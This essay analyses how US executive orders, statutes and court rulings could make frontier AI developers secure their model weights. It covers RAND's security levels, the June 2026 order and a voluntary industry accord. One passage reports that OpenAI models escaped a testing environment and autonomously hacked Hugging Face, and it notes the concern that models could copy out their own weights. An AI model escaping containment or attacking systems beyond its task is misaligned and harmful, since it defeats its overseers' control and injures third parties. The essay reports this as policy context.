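# Executive Orders, Statutes and the Power to Require Security from Frontier AI Developers

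## What security requirements ask of AI developers, and which kinds of law can impose them

Security requirements for artificial intelligence are binding duties to protect an AI model, and the computers around it, from theft, tampering and misuse. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a few companies, called frontier developers, build at great expense. In the United States, a president can order federal agencies to secure the AI systems they run. To make a private company do the same, the government needs either a power granted by law or the company's agreement. Which law it can use depends on what the company would have to do.

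### What needs protecting, and from whom

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which developers call its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), supplies much of the vocabulary for protecting weights and explains why they are worth stealing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the finished file avoids those costs, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs to know the model's design, which can perhaps be inferred from the file, and to pay for running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Nobody can recall a leaked file, and by 2024 RAND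 counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked permanently.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows, because the file runs to terabytes and few people need to read all of it. Know-how is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that it sits in source code, documents and employees' heads, and that some of it can leave in a brief conversation. Without stealing either, a rival can also train its own model on the answers that another company's model gives, a technique called distillation. A joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 names six Chinese firms that drew billions of tokens out of American models this way. So a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value.

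The weights also need protection in more than one place. RAND lists five settings: training, research, the company's own internal use, the service that customers reach over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A duty to protect weights therefore has to cover training clusters, serving computers and sometimes other companies' buildings, because an attacker could steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on a badly guarded server.

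RAND catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They include exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords, but also bribery, extortion, planting a spy as a job candidate, and using a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and an insider need not be an employee. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor.

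The newest kind of attacker is the model itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The models had first broken out of a testing environment, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports. A law that required reports only of stolen weights would not have covered this attack, because the models were attacking another company's computers. But a model that can break out of a test may also be able to copy its own weights out, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, class such models as a form of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of the problem, though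 their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI security" to include protecting model weights, containing malicious AI agents, and using AI to strengthen cyber defences. A legal duty has to be narrower, and an advantage of choosing weights is that an inspector can find them.

### The five security levels

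Calling a system secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. It also drew up a list of measures for each level after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure from RAND's list |
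|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops or other local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
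| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in storage sit on a network with no link to the outside world |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has every measure listed for SL1 through SL3. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The SL4 measure works because model weights are much larger than a chatbot's replies. If the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, many replies of a few kilobytes each can pass, but a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days of uninterrupted copying, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work.

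That disagreement is typical of the upper levels, though the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It also calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a legislature could not simply copy the table into a bill.

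Others have since begun writing the missing standard, at least for the top level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, and their first draft adapts the federal government's catalogue of security controls. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. To defend against such an attacker, they would keep the weights in sealed enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network cut off from the internet. They aim to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029. One open question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough on its own, or whether it needs the government's help and perhaps new statutory authority.

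*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 today. If that is right, a law requiring SL3 would mostly codify current practice, though it would also stop companies from weakening their security, and a law requiring SL5 would demand security that no developer has yet built.

### The kinds of duty a law can impose

The most direct duty is to adopt a standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes standards that prescribe specific measures, such as how to apply encryption, from standards that set a required result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Prescriptive standards leave less room for argument over whether a company has complied. Standards based on results work better for new threats and varied companies, but they need a regulator skilled enough to judge whether an unfamiliar arrangement is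 good enough. That skill would be scarce for frontier AI, where experts disagree about what works.

A duty to admit inspectors lets outsiders check the company's security. The inspectors may be officials or accredited private auditors, and they may walk through the data centre, read documents, or try to break in themselves. This is the most intrusive duty because it brings outsiders close to what the company is trying to keep secret. It also adds to the number of people a spy could recruit.

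A duty to test models before release concerns what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. It bears on security because the results can determine how much protection the model's weights need. Companies already link capabilities to security in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covers twelve such policies and finds capability thresholds and weight security among their common elements. The federal government has so far only invited companies to submit models early, under a voluntary framework of June 2026. A mandatory test would raise the harder question of whether the government could hold back a model that failed.

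A law that requires incident reporting must settle what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how fast it must arrive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that New York's law on frontier models sets a deadline of 72 hours, while California's law and the European Union's code of practice vary the deadline with the severity of the event. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone finds them. The deadline can sensibly run only from when the developer learns of the theft, so a developer that does not look for intrusions will have nothing to report. For reporting to work, the standard therefore has to include monitoring.

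The lightest duty is to publish a plan describing the risks the company sees and the safeguards it intends, with the sensitive parts removed. CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks and found this duty in all of them, and security measures in all except a proposal from Anthropic. Modest American state bills that resemble what companies already do have become law, while the most demanding bills have failed. A published plan lets outsiders compare companies' promises, but unless the law also sets a minimum, each company chooses how much to promise.

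### The ranking of American law

When two kinds of American law conflict, the higher one prevails. The Constitution ranks highest. It divides power among the branches and levels of government and denies some powers to all of them. Statutes, the laws that Congress passes, rank next. A statute can bind any company that Congress has the power to regulate. It can also create an agency, set fines and authorise money for inspectors.

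Regulations rank below statutes, and agencies write them under power that a statute gave them. A valid regulation binds a company as firmly as the statute does, but a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond what Congress granted. Executive orders rank below regulations. An executive order is a signed directive from the president to the officials who work under him, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. It applies to a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over that company. The president can use an order to tell an agency to start rewriting a regulation, but the order itself doesn't change the regulation.

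The government can write security terms into any purchase contract, but a developer can avoid those terms by declining the business. The last category is the voluntary pledge, such as the company policies that METR examined, which the company wrote and can generally rewrite.

This ranking determines which rule prevails, not how strict a rule is. A contract for secret military work may well require more security than any existing statute. Existing security rules also fall at different levels of the ranking. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American regimes and found that they rested variously on statutes, an executive order, contract terms and an industry body's own rules.

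The United States also divides power among federal, state and local governments. Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, such as commerce between the states and national defence. States don't need a specific assignment, because they have a general power to protect health and safety and to regulate business within their borders, as long as they respect the Constitution. Cities and counties have the powers that their state has given them. Each state has a hierarchy of laws similar to the federal one, with its own constitution, statutes and regulations, and a governor who signs executive orders. A valid federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it, and state law can preempt local law in the same way.

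### The sample duty

All these instruments can be compared using one example rule. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to protect the model's weights to a set standard, admit government inspectors, and report a theft within 72 hours.

The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is the number of arithmetic steps in the training run. American bills often define their scope by a threshold like this, which CSIS traces to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. Its appeal is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures computation rather than danger, and a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers could fall below it. A real law would also need an exception for developers that publish their weights, because, as RAND observes,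 there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

Each part of the rule requires a different legal power. The standard requires authority to write technical rules and keep them current. Inspection requires a right to enter private premises and examine trade secrets. Reporting requires the least, little more than an office to receive the reports and a penalty for failing to file them. A legal instrument may be able to impose one part but not another, and it may bind only some developers. A purchasing contract, for example, can give inspectors access only to the data centres of companies that signed it. The test for every instrument, from a presidential order to a county ordinance, is which of the three parts it can impose, on which developers, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

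## How an executive order binds the federal government

In an executive order, the president tells federal officials what to do with the powers they already hold, and they obey because he can replace them. Frontier developers don't work for him, so most of the clauses in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, command officials, while those meant for developers only invite them to cooperate.

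### From signature to action

The president's authority begins with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive power" in him and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Some orders rest on Article II alone. For example, a president can decide which terms his officials use without authorization from Congress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

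An executive order that calls for action names an official, a task and usually a deadline. The official needs legal power to carry out the task, and the order can't supply a power that Congress withheld. If no statute lets a department inspect private data centres, the order doesn't give its secretary the right to enter them. The official also needs money, which only Congress can appropriate, and federal law forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided.

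The president can dismiss an official who ignores the order, but there is rarely any other sanction. Section 5(c) of the June order, a standard clause, denies everyone outside the government any right to enforce the order in court. So when an agency misses one of the deadlines, it is up to the White House to notice and respond.

### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Until recently, the president could not use the threat of dismissal across the whole government. Congress had created dozens of commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members the president could remove only for a cause like neglect of duty, not for disagreeing with him about policy. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

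On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that case 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will any officer who exercises some of it. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in the name of the United States. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too.

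The Court made at least one exception the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, where it kept the protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition". The Court also left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted chaos while courts and agencies work out such questions.

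The *Slaughter* ruling makes little difference to the June order, which addresses ordinary departments and White House offices. It would matter more for an order aimed at a body like the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves cybersecurity standards for the power grid. The president can now probably dismiss the commission's members if they refuse to follow an instruction. But the ruling did not expand the commission's powers, which don't extend to an AI company's model weights.

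The ruling also constrains Congress. If Congress created a commission to regulate AI security, it probably could not protect the members from dismissal by the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests weaker substitutes, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority vote before the commission can act. These requirements would slow down both the president and the commission.

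### What the June order commands

Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back at the last moment because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Section 1 of the order he later signed only states a policy of working with industry, and the commands are in sections 2 to 4.

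| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | 30 days |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Release Binding Operational Directives and guidance to defend civilian agencies and spread AI-enabled defensive tools | 30 days |
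| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, with companies that choose to join | 30 days |
| 2(e) | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
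| 3(a) | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities | 60 days |
| 3(b) | The same three | Design a voluntary framework with AI developers | 60 days |
| 4 | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

These clauses vary considerably in how much they demand. Sections 2(a) and 2(b) call for "appropriate and expeditious action" but set no standard for systems to meet, so it would be hard to show that an official had disobeyed. Section 4 creates no new crimes. It only gives certain cases higher priority for prosecution under laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud that already applied to everyone.

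Section 2(c) has more force because it relies on a statute. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines a Binding Operational Directive as a compulsory direction to an agency, issued to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The Act authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue these directives, and a separate provision makes the head of each agency responsible for complying. The Secretary acts through CISA, an agency within the department. In a November 2021 directive, CISA published a list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting and gave agencies two weeks to fix the newer ones.

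The Secretary of Homeland Security has no general authority over the Secretary of Agriculture and, without the Act, could only ask the Department of Agriculture to patch its systems. The Act lets one department give another orders on cybersecurity, even if no president has signed an order about it. It imposes no fine on an agency that falls behind, but agencies report on their security to the Office of Management and Budget and to Congress, which can challenge their budgets.

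The Act is also why the order has three separate clauses about defending government computers. Homeland Security's directives don't reach national security systems, such as those used to handle intelligence or command troops, and Congress left the military's other systems to the military. The order therefore covers these two groups of systems in sections 2(a) and 2(b).

These directives apply only to federal civilian systems, so they don't cover a developer's own training cluster. If a civilian agency ran a frontier model on its own servers, a directive could impose all three parts of the sample duty by requiring the agency to protect its copy of the weights, let CISA check the work and report a theft within 72 hours. Under section 2(c)(iii), CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, but it can't use a directive to make them install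 anything.

The president issued a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after the order. Presidents use such memoranda mainly to direct defence and intelligence agencies, and sometimes keep them classified. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whatever the president calls it, so a memorandum gives him no more power over a private company than an order does.

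### What the order asks of developers

Under section 3(a), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is how good a model is at hacking, which is closer to the danger than the 10^26 operations in the sample duty. But the process is classified, so a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered, and section 3(b) lets it ask.

The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together. Crowell & Moring describe the period as 30 days before public release, which is later than the endpoint in the order's text. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

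Three clauses limit the order. Under section 3(c), section 3 can't be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval before a developer builds or releases a model. Section 5(b) makes the whole order subject to existing law and available money. Under section 5(c), outsiders can't sue over a missed deadline, and a developer can't rely on the order to demand a review of its model.

Section 3(c) restricts only what officials can do under section 3. It does not affect the powers that other laws give them, including the export control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same month.

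The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later.

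More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, attended a closed meeting about the framework on 4 August, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, and the White House had not yet put any one official in charge.

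### The accord of 29 September

Eight weeks later the president and six companies signed a separate document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House meeting but didn't sign.

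The accord contains four voluntary steps. The companies agree to adopt "robust internal controls" over their models, to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the results. The controls respond to the year's hacking incidents and are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems without authorization. Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord also leaves room for turning the steps into law later.

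In October Trump gave oversight of AI to a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and got them to commit to dates. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is by 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the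 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This falls short of the sample duty because the company hires its own auditor rather than facing a government inspector, and writes its own minimum standards rather than meeting standards set for it. None of the dated commitments covers reporting stolen weights.

### What happens to a company that declines

The June order imposes no formal penalty on a developer that withholds its model, and it gives the government no power to stop a release. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord either. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's.

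In practice, refusing may be harder. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Events in June partly support her view. 高 reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its top models offline, and that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners.

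The government used export law to compel Anthropic, and OpenAI complied with a request, so neither episode shows that the June order itself can compel anybody. Still, a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary framework will consider what else the government could do to it. Relying on this kind of pressure is a problem because nobody can tell in advance what will trigger it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and questioned its basis for restricting Anthropic.

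### Why the White House prefers cooperation

In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the fact sheet that accompanied the June order, the White House contrasts its approach with President Biden's "top-down" regulation. It argues that private companies lead the world in AI, so the government should work with them and get the best technology into use quickly. On the day of the accord, Vance made a similar case for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

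There are also practical arguments. Trump said the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete, which suggests that a detailed statute might become obsolete too. A voluntary arrangement can at least start immediately, and the companies agreed to the December dates about nine weeks after signing.

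Trump also argued that companies already have enough reason to act responsibly because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote him in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. This is partly right for the theft of weights, since a developer that loses them has given a rival the product of an expensive training run. But the developer doesn't bear the whole loss, because a thief could use the model to attack hospitals and harm their patients. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objects to the accord on these grounds, arguing that developers racing one another make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. He wants regulation and legal liability.

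The accord leaves that race as it was, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under it.

### How easily a president can undo an order

An executive order stays in force, even after the president who signed it leaves office, until he or a successor changes it. Either can do so with a signature, without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or a reason. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI at the start of his second term, and the next president could do the same to the order of June 2026.

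Some of the results would outlast the order. A Binding Operational Directive rests on the 2014 Act, so it would continue to bind agencies until the Department of Homeland Security withdrew it. A regulation issued because of an order would also remain in force, and the agency would generally need a new rulemaking to repeal it. The voluntary framework has no similar legal basis, so a new president could stop running it immediately, and companies could stop taking part even before then.

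Security work can easily outlast a presidency. The group drafting a standard for SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, hopes to make it available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. If a federal agency began protecting its own models to that level now, with only an executive order requiring it, a new president might well revoke the order before the work was finished.

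## When an executive order can bind a private company

A president needs legal power to command a domestic company, and that power nearly always comes from a statute. The leading case on a president who acted without one is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, so hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3.

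Justice Black, writing for the majority, held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, let the president take private property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them. Truman's command of the armed forces did not allow him to seize factories at home to prevent a strike. In 1947, Congress had also considered giving presidents the power to seize property in labour disputes and had decided against it.

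Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories based on what Congress had done about the subject. The sample duty could fall into any of the three.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A version of the sample duty |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | A statute lets him demand security reports from companies, and he orders developers to report thefts |
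| Nothing either way | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | No statute covers the subject, and he orders developers to protect their weights on his own authority |
| Shown that it opposes the action | At its "lowest ebb" | A statute makes inspections voluntary, and he orders developers to admit inspectors |

Justice Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the weakest category of presidential power because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with strikes and Truman had not used them.

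The middle row gives a president less power than it seems to. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. But that was a settlement with a foreign government, a practice Congress had long tolerated. An order telling a company in San Francisco how to build its data centre looks much more like the seizure of the steel mills. An administration that wants to bind frontier developers will therefore look for a statute, and in 2023 the Biden administration relied on two.

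### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to impose requirements on private companies and named the Defense Production Act as the authority.

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

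Each company had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and the physical and digital measures protecting them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A separate clause covered anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, defined as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

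The order's reporting requirement was close to the one in the sample duty, but it set no 72-hour deadline for reporting thefts. The order also set no security standard, so a developer that protected its weights poorly could have complied by truthfully reporting how it protected them.

The Commerce Department sent a first round of questions in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required a company to tell the department every quarter whether it was carrying out a covered training run or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions, including some about weight security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were over the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking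 office.

The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department but left the statute unchanged, so a later president could give the same instruction again. While the order was in force, no court decided whether the statute supports such an instruction.

### Surveys or standing rules

The Biden administration used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, and inspect books, premises and property, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

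The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for surveys. A typical recent one, announced in November 2026 and listed by Newsroom America under the Defense Production Act, asks roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back industrial 3D printing for the military. Such a survey has a defined subject and an end. Critics of the AI rule argued that Congress intended only this kind of inquiry, and that a permanent duty to report every quarter amounts to regulating an industry. They can point to section 705's requirement that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts and make sure that no other agency already has the data. They can also point out that the Act is about production, and that whether a chatbot would help somebody make a pathogen has little to do with whether the military can buy the supplies it needs.

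The reply starts with the Act's text, where Congress wrote "by regulation" and mentioned the keeping of records. Both are hard to explain if it meant to allow only one-off questionnaires. The Act's definition of national defence also covers protecting critical infrastructure as well as weapons. And the military uses frontier models, so it has an obvious interest in knowing whether a foreign intelligence service is about to steal one from a supplier.

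The reply seems the better argument about regular reporting itself. The objection about subject matter is harder to answer, but it applies more strongly to some of the 2023 order's demands than to others. Red-team results on biological weapons have little to do with industrial capacity, whereas the physical security of model weights, a defence supplier's most valuable asset, is closely related to it. A court would therefore probably be most likely to uphold the order's questions about weights.

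Title I of the Act contains a second power over companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, but only after he finds that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This power helps a government that can't get enough of a product, but it seems poorly suited to making a product secure. A developer compelled to serve the Pentagon first could go on guarding its weights as badly as before unless the contract itself contained security terms, which the government would obtain through its power as a purchaser.

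### An Act with six days left to run

The Defense Production Act is much weaker now than it was when Truman could have tried to use it. It originally contained seven sets of powers, including those to requisition property and settle labour disputes. Congress renewed only three of them in 1953 and let the rest expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president can no longer use the Act to requisition property such as steel or model weights.

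The surviving powers are also temporary. In December 2025 Congress moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved it again, to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that law on 2 September, so the powers are still in force as of 5 December 2026.

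Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but sometimes late. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. A reporting rule for AI developers that rested on the Act would be open to challenge during any such lapse.

It is unclear whether the power to gather information under section 705 would lapse if most of the Defense Production Act expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that would remain in force after the expiry date, and section 705 isn't among them. But section 705 entitles the president to gather information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that those words extend the power for two years, though the information would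 still have to be used to administer an Act that had mostly ceased to operate.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the powers for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill would also narrow Title I, letting the president use it only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

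### Emergency powers over foreign dealings

The second statute the Biden order relied on was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents mainly use to impose sanctions. To use it, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president may then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, including by investigating, regulating, compelling or prohibiting transactions that involve it.

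Declaring an emergency is easy. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the Act are still running, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. For AI, President Biden relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015, so he didn't need to declare a new one.

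The real limit is the requirement of a foreign interest, and Biden's order stayed within it. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be useful for hacking. The rules would also have required the companies to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked who their customers were. The department published its proposal in January 2024. It also included identity checks on the cloud companies' own foreign customers, which Trump had asked for in an order of January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order.

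These rules would have bound American companies, but only in their dealings with foreigners. It is harder to find authority in the Act for a duty to protect weights that an American developer trained and keeps in the United States. An administration might argue that several frontier developers have foreign shareholders, and that the words "any interest" are very broad. But nearly all large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so this reading would let the president regulate almost every one of them, and a court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress meant this.

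The Act also bars the president from using it to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The listed examples include books, films and compact discs. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

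Whether model weights count as informational material is unsettled. Anyone can send them over the internet, and Congress said that format doesn't matter. But nobody reads weights like a book, and their value lies in what a computer does with them. If they do count, a president could not use the emergency act to forbid a company to send them abroad, and a company might challenge a duty to secure them as an indirect form of the same ban. Export-control law, which was the basis for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, is a separate matter.

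### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act gives the president no power to impose tariffs.

Part of the reasoning applies only to taxes. A tariff is a tax, the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and Roberts could find no statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. A reporting duty for cloud companies raises no money, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Roberts also described the verbs in the Act as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and the latter fairly describes a cloud company renting computers to a foreign customer. The Court expressly declined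 to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

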